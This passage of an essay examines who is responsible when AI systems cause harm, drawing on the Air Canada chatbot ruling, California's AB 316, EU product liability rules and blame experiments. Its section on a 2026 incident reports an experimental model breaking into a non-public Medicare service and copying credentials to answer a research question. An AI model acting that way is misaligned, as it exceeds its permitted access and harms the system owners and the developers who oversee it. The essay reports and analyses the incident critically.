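
Marc Champagne and Ryan Tonkens proposed in 2015 that a person of high enough standing could accept responsibility for a military robot before anyone uses it, even for acts that this person could neither predict nor prevent. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 contains a similar idea. A company must take responsibility for each self-driving system that the government authorises, and the person in the driver's seat is generally not criminally liable for how the car drives itself.

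Such arrangements ensure that somebody explains, repairs and pays. They are less convincing as a source of blame, since a general who signs a form has acted no worse if the robot later misfires than if it works. They can also lead to the wrong person being blamed. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a human operator who takes the blame for a system they had little control over, much as the front of a car absorbs a collision. This could happen to a clerk whom the agency names as "responsible for the model" and who gets 300 of its emails a day to approve.

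### Many hands

Some people doubt that learning machines create a new problem. In the 1980s a radiation machine called Therac-25 gave six patients massive overdoses that contributed to three deaths. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists software errors, poor testing, exaggerated claims of reliability, a bad interface and a weak response to early accident reports among the causes. One operator had learned to ignore the machine's cryptic error messages because most had nothing to do with safety. Investigators found it hard to blame any single person, because each failure alone might not have been fatal. Philosophers call this the problem of many hands. It also arose after two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in 2018 and 2019.

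The comparison shows that people coped with scattered responsibility long before machine learning. But in a case of many hands, several people have each done something a little wrong, and it is hard to work out how much each contributed. In Matthias's gap, everyone may have behaved properly. Real accidents with AI will usually involve plenty of ordinary failings, such as a skipped test or an ignored warning, so the pure gap may be rarer than the literature suggests. Still, investigators of the Therac-25 could find the faulty lines of code and say who should have caught them, whereas there are no such lines to find when a language model lies to a tenant.

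### Changing the question

These arguments all assume that we first decide whether a machine is a moral agent and then decide how to treat it. Behdadi and Munthe (2020), in *A Normative Approach to Artificial Moral Agency*, propose dropping the first step. They reviewed the debate between a "standard" view, on which moral agents need rationality, free will and consciousness, and a functionalist view, on which the right behaviour is enough. They found that the two sides often use key words differently and may not be answering the same question. They also found that the debate gives little guidance on what to do with actual machines. They would instead ask how far, and in what ways, machines *should* take part in practices that normally assume moral agency, such as holding someone responsible.

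One advantage is that a practice has parts, and a machine might fit some of them. The table applies this idea to the false claim about the court.

| What people ask of a wrongdoer | Could the agency's model do it? | What people still have to do |
|---|---|---|
| Explain what happened | It can write an explanation, which may not be the true one | Check the explanation against the records |
| Stop doing it | Perhaps, if a correction carries over to new cases | Test whether it does |
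| Give the money back | No, it owns nothing | Repay the tenant |
| Feel remorse | Nobody has shown that it can | Apologise |

Carissa Véliz objects that this approach evades the question. In her view, people should blame something only if it can understand what it did and answer for it, so anyone who decides to treat a machine as open to blame has already taken a view on whether it is a moral agent. If the agency scolded its model in front of the tenant, the tenant could reasonably ask what purpose that served.

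Her objection is convincing about remorse and punishment but not about the other rows. A court can order the agency to repay the money, and an engineer can test a correction, and neither needs a theory of moral agency. Behdadi and Munthe could add that even blame has purposes, such as changing behaviour, that someone could assess case by case. They report, however, that writers who think blame requires consciousness say it loses its meaning if the one blamed feels no shame or remorse, and listing blame's useful effects doesn't answer that objection. Behdadi and Munthe also acknowledge the unsolved problem of deciding which artificial things are candidates for inclusion. It's hard to see how to exclude the deposit spreadsheet without mentioning what it can't do.

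### An airline and its chatbot

A small Canadian case shows that a court may need little theory to decide who answers for a system. In November 2022 Jake Moffatt's grandmother died, and Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved relatives. The chatbot replied that travellers could apply within 90 days of the ticket date, even after the journey. It linked to a page with the opposite rule, that the airline did not give the discount after travel. Moffatt bought two tickets at full price, applied a few days later and got no refund.

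In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), Christopher Rivers of the Civil Resolution Tribunal records the airline's argument that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, "including a chatbot". He took this to mean, in effect, that the chatbot was "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions", and called it a remarkable submission. The "separate legal entity" wording is his, though news reports often attribute it to the airline. He answered that a chatbot is just part of a website, and that a company is responsible for all of its website. He also saw no reason why customers should have to check one part of the site against another.

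Moffatt had paid 1,630.36 Canadian dollars and would have paid 979.48 at the reduced fare. The tribunal awarded the difference of 650.88, and interest and fees brought the total to 812.02.

Calling the chatbot an agent would not have helped Air Canada, because a company can't avoid paying merely by showing that something else acted on its behalf. Employers are normally responsible for what their staff tell customers, and the airline's argument would also have excused it for what its human employees said.

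The decision rests on negligence, so it leaves harder cases open. Rivers found that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make its chatbot accurate, an easy conclusion because the chatbot contradicted the airline's own page. If an airline had tested its chatbot on 100,000 questions and monitored it daily, and the chatbot still gave one wrong answer, a customer who relied on that answer might lose. Barry Sookman's *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a lawyer's commentary, describes the ruling as an incremental step from earlier law on people's liability for their pre-programmed tools. Air Canada told the tribunal nothing about how its chatbot worked, so the case can't show how a court would treat behaviour that emerged from training.

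### A break-in that no employee ordered

In June 2026 OpenAI was training and testing a much more capable system, an experimental model that it did not plan to release and that ran without the full safeguards of its public products. One of the model's tasks was to research government spending per person on medicines for skin conditions in Victoria, Australia, and OpenAI meant it to use published statistics. IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026) reports that the model instead got into the non-public part of a Medicare statistics service, where it ran commands, copied internal files and credentials, and wrote files of its own. OpenAI found no evidence that the model had opened anyone's medical records.

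OpenAI discovered this in August, while reviewing old training runs after its agents broke into another company in July. It told the Australian government on 10 September by emailing a public address, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026). In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), OpenAI apologises for both the access and the response. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, appeared before a parliamentary inquiry in Sydney on 6 October. Sam Altman, who runs the company, declined to attend.

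Kwon told the inquiry that AI agents "can be used in an accidental way, which is what happened here" (quoted in Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*). "Accidental" is a fair description of the company's intentions but an odd one of what the model did, because a system that finds a way in and then copies credentials has not got in by chance. In the sense in which a program can pursue a goal, this one pursued the answer to its question, and it broke in to get that answer. The same event can therefore be an accident for the company and a purposeful act by the system, and a complete report would include both descriptions.

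OpenAI may not have been able to foresee the incident, which it called a new kind and which happened before the July attack made headlines. But the company controlled the decision to run an experimental model with internet access and reduced safeguards. The delay is easier to judge, since no machine was responsible for it. KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’* reports Kwon's explanation that staff had been "thinking about this as a technical situation" and had wanted to contact their technical counterparts. A burglary by an employee would probably have reached a minister's office sooner. Treating the system as malfunctioning equipment seems to have affected how people behaved as well as how they talked.

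The legal consequences have been modest so far. In September, Australian Prime Minister Anthony Albanese warned that OpenAI would face legal consequences after a hack (Combs, 2026, *OpenAI ‘will face legal consequences’ after hack, Australia’s PM says*). By November, the federal police had received no formal report of a crime and had opened no investigation, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*. Albanese did not answer directly when asked whether OpenAI had escaped charges because it had not technically broken the law.

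On 10 November his government announced plans for an AI safety regulator and compulsory reporting of such incidents, which had been voluntary (The Standard's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*). It will also consider a "failure to prevent" offence for a company that did not take reasonable steps to prevent harm done by a model it developed. Tony Burke, the minister for cybersecurity, said nobody should be able to argue that they "didn't know the computer was loaded". The proposed offence would turn a standard for how the model ought to behave into a duty for its maker, as with Wilfrid Sellars's clock and its keeper. Prosecutors would not have to show that the model intended anything, but they would have to show which steps were reasonable, and a company that had taken them all would not be guilty.

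### Pleading that the machine did it

Under California's AB 316, a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system that allegedly caused harm may not argue in a civil lawsuit that the AI "autonomously caused the harm to the plaintiff" (GovBuddy, *AB 316*). LegiScan's *CA AB316* (2025) records that the Assembly passed the bill 78 to 0 in its final vote, and that it was added to the state's statutes on 13 October 2025 as section 1714.46 of the Civil Code. It took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the law firm Baker Botts.

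The law creates no new duty to pay, so a plaintiff still has to prove a case under the existing rules. Defendants can still present evidence about causation, foreseeability, and how far other people were at fault. Suppose the tenant sues the agency in California over the false claim about the court. The agency may not argue that the model did it on its own, but it may argue that no reasonable agency could have foreseen such a claim, or that the model's maker had hidden a known fault.

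AB 316 stops a defendant from blaming the machine, but the defendant can still make Matthias's point that nobody could have foreseen what it would do. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 316* (2025), written while the bill was before the Assembly, warned that learning systems can behave in ways developers can't foresee, and that courts may struggle to apply rules about foreseeable harm and blameworthy conduct.

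The European Union has gone further for some kinds of harm by not requiring proof of fault. Its 2024 Product Liability Directive treats software, including AI, as a product, and makes manufacturers pay when a defective product kills or injures someone, damages private property or destroys personal data. When courts assess whether a product is defective, they have to consider its ability to keep learning after release. The rules cover products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. They would not help a tenant who had merely overpaid, because they don't cover purely financial losses. The European Commission proposed a separate directive on fault-based claims about AI, but dropped it in 2025.

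### Do people blame the machine, and blame people less?

The public may treat a chatbot as a culprit even if judges refuse to. In 2021, Gabriel Lima, Nina Grgić-Hlača and Meeyoung Cha ran two experiments, with 200 participants each, in which either a person or an AI system made or advised on bail decisions. Participants blamed the AI about as much as the person for the same decision. They assigned the person more responsibility of other kinds, such as the duty to take care of what happens next, but expected both to justify their decisions.

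In two further studies by Lima and colleagues, with 3,559 participants in total, people wanted to punish automated agents even though they attributed no mental states to them and did not think punishment would deter them or give them what they deserved. People were also unwilling to let machines own assets that could be used to pay fines.

People can blame a machine without blaming the humans involved any less, just as two people who rob a shop together can both be fully to blame. In a 2021 experiment, Markus Kneer and Michael Stuart tested whether blaming an AI system reduces the blame placed on its human user. The 347 participants read about a system that risked poisoning people with a new fertiliser, and the system's abilities varied between groups. The more sophisticated the system, the more willing people were to say that it knew of the risk, and the results suggested that some blame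 then shifted to it from the user.

Whom people blame for what an AI does can depend on how researchers ask. In experiments published in 2024, Minjoo Joo gave some participants humanlike details about an AI, such as a name, an age and a hobby. These details led participants to blame the AI more and the company less when they had to weigh the parties against one another. When participants rated each party separately, the details did not reduce the company's blame. The first method partly builds in its result, because if people have 100 points to distribute and raise the AI's share from 10 to 30, the other parties must lose 20 points. However, a jury that divides fault by percentages faces the same constraint, so the first method may be closer to what happens in some courts.

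Edmond Awad and colleagues found in 2020 that blame can instead shift away from the machine. Participants read about a car, controlled jointly by a human and a machine, that killed a pedestrian. If only one of the two had made a mistake, people blamed that one more, whether it was the human or the machine. If both had made mistakes, people blamed the machine less. This is consistent with Elish's crumple zone, and it could leave a manufacturer with less blame than it deserves if people hold no one responsible for the machine's share.

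All these studies use short stories, and people's ratings may differ from what they would do. Till Feier, Jan Gogoll and Matthias Uhl ran a laboratory experiment in which participants could punish one another. Decision-makers who passed a harmful choice to a machine escaped punishment more easily than those who passed it to another person.

A company can also escape some blame when its software does not seem like a person. Yochanan Bigman and colleagues (2023) ran eight studies on hiring that discriminated against women. Participants were less outraged when an algorithm had discriminated than when a human had, and less inclined to hold the company responsible or legally liable. This seemed to be because they thought an algorithm had no motives and could not be prejudiced. In Kneer and Stuart's experiment, by contrast, people excused the user partly because the machine seemed to know what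 it was doing.
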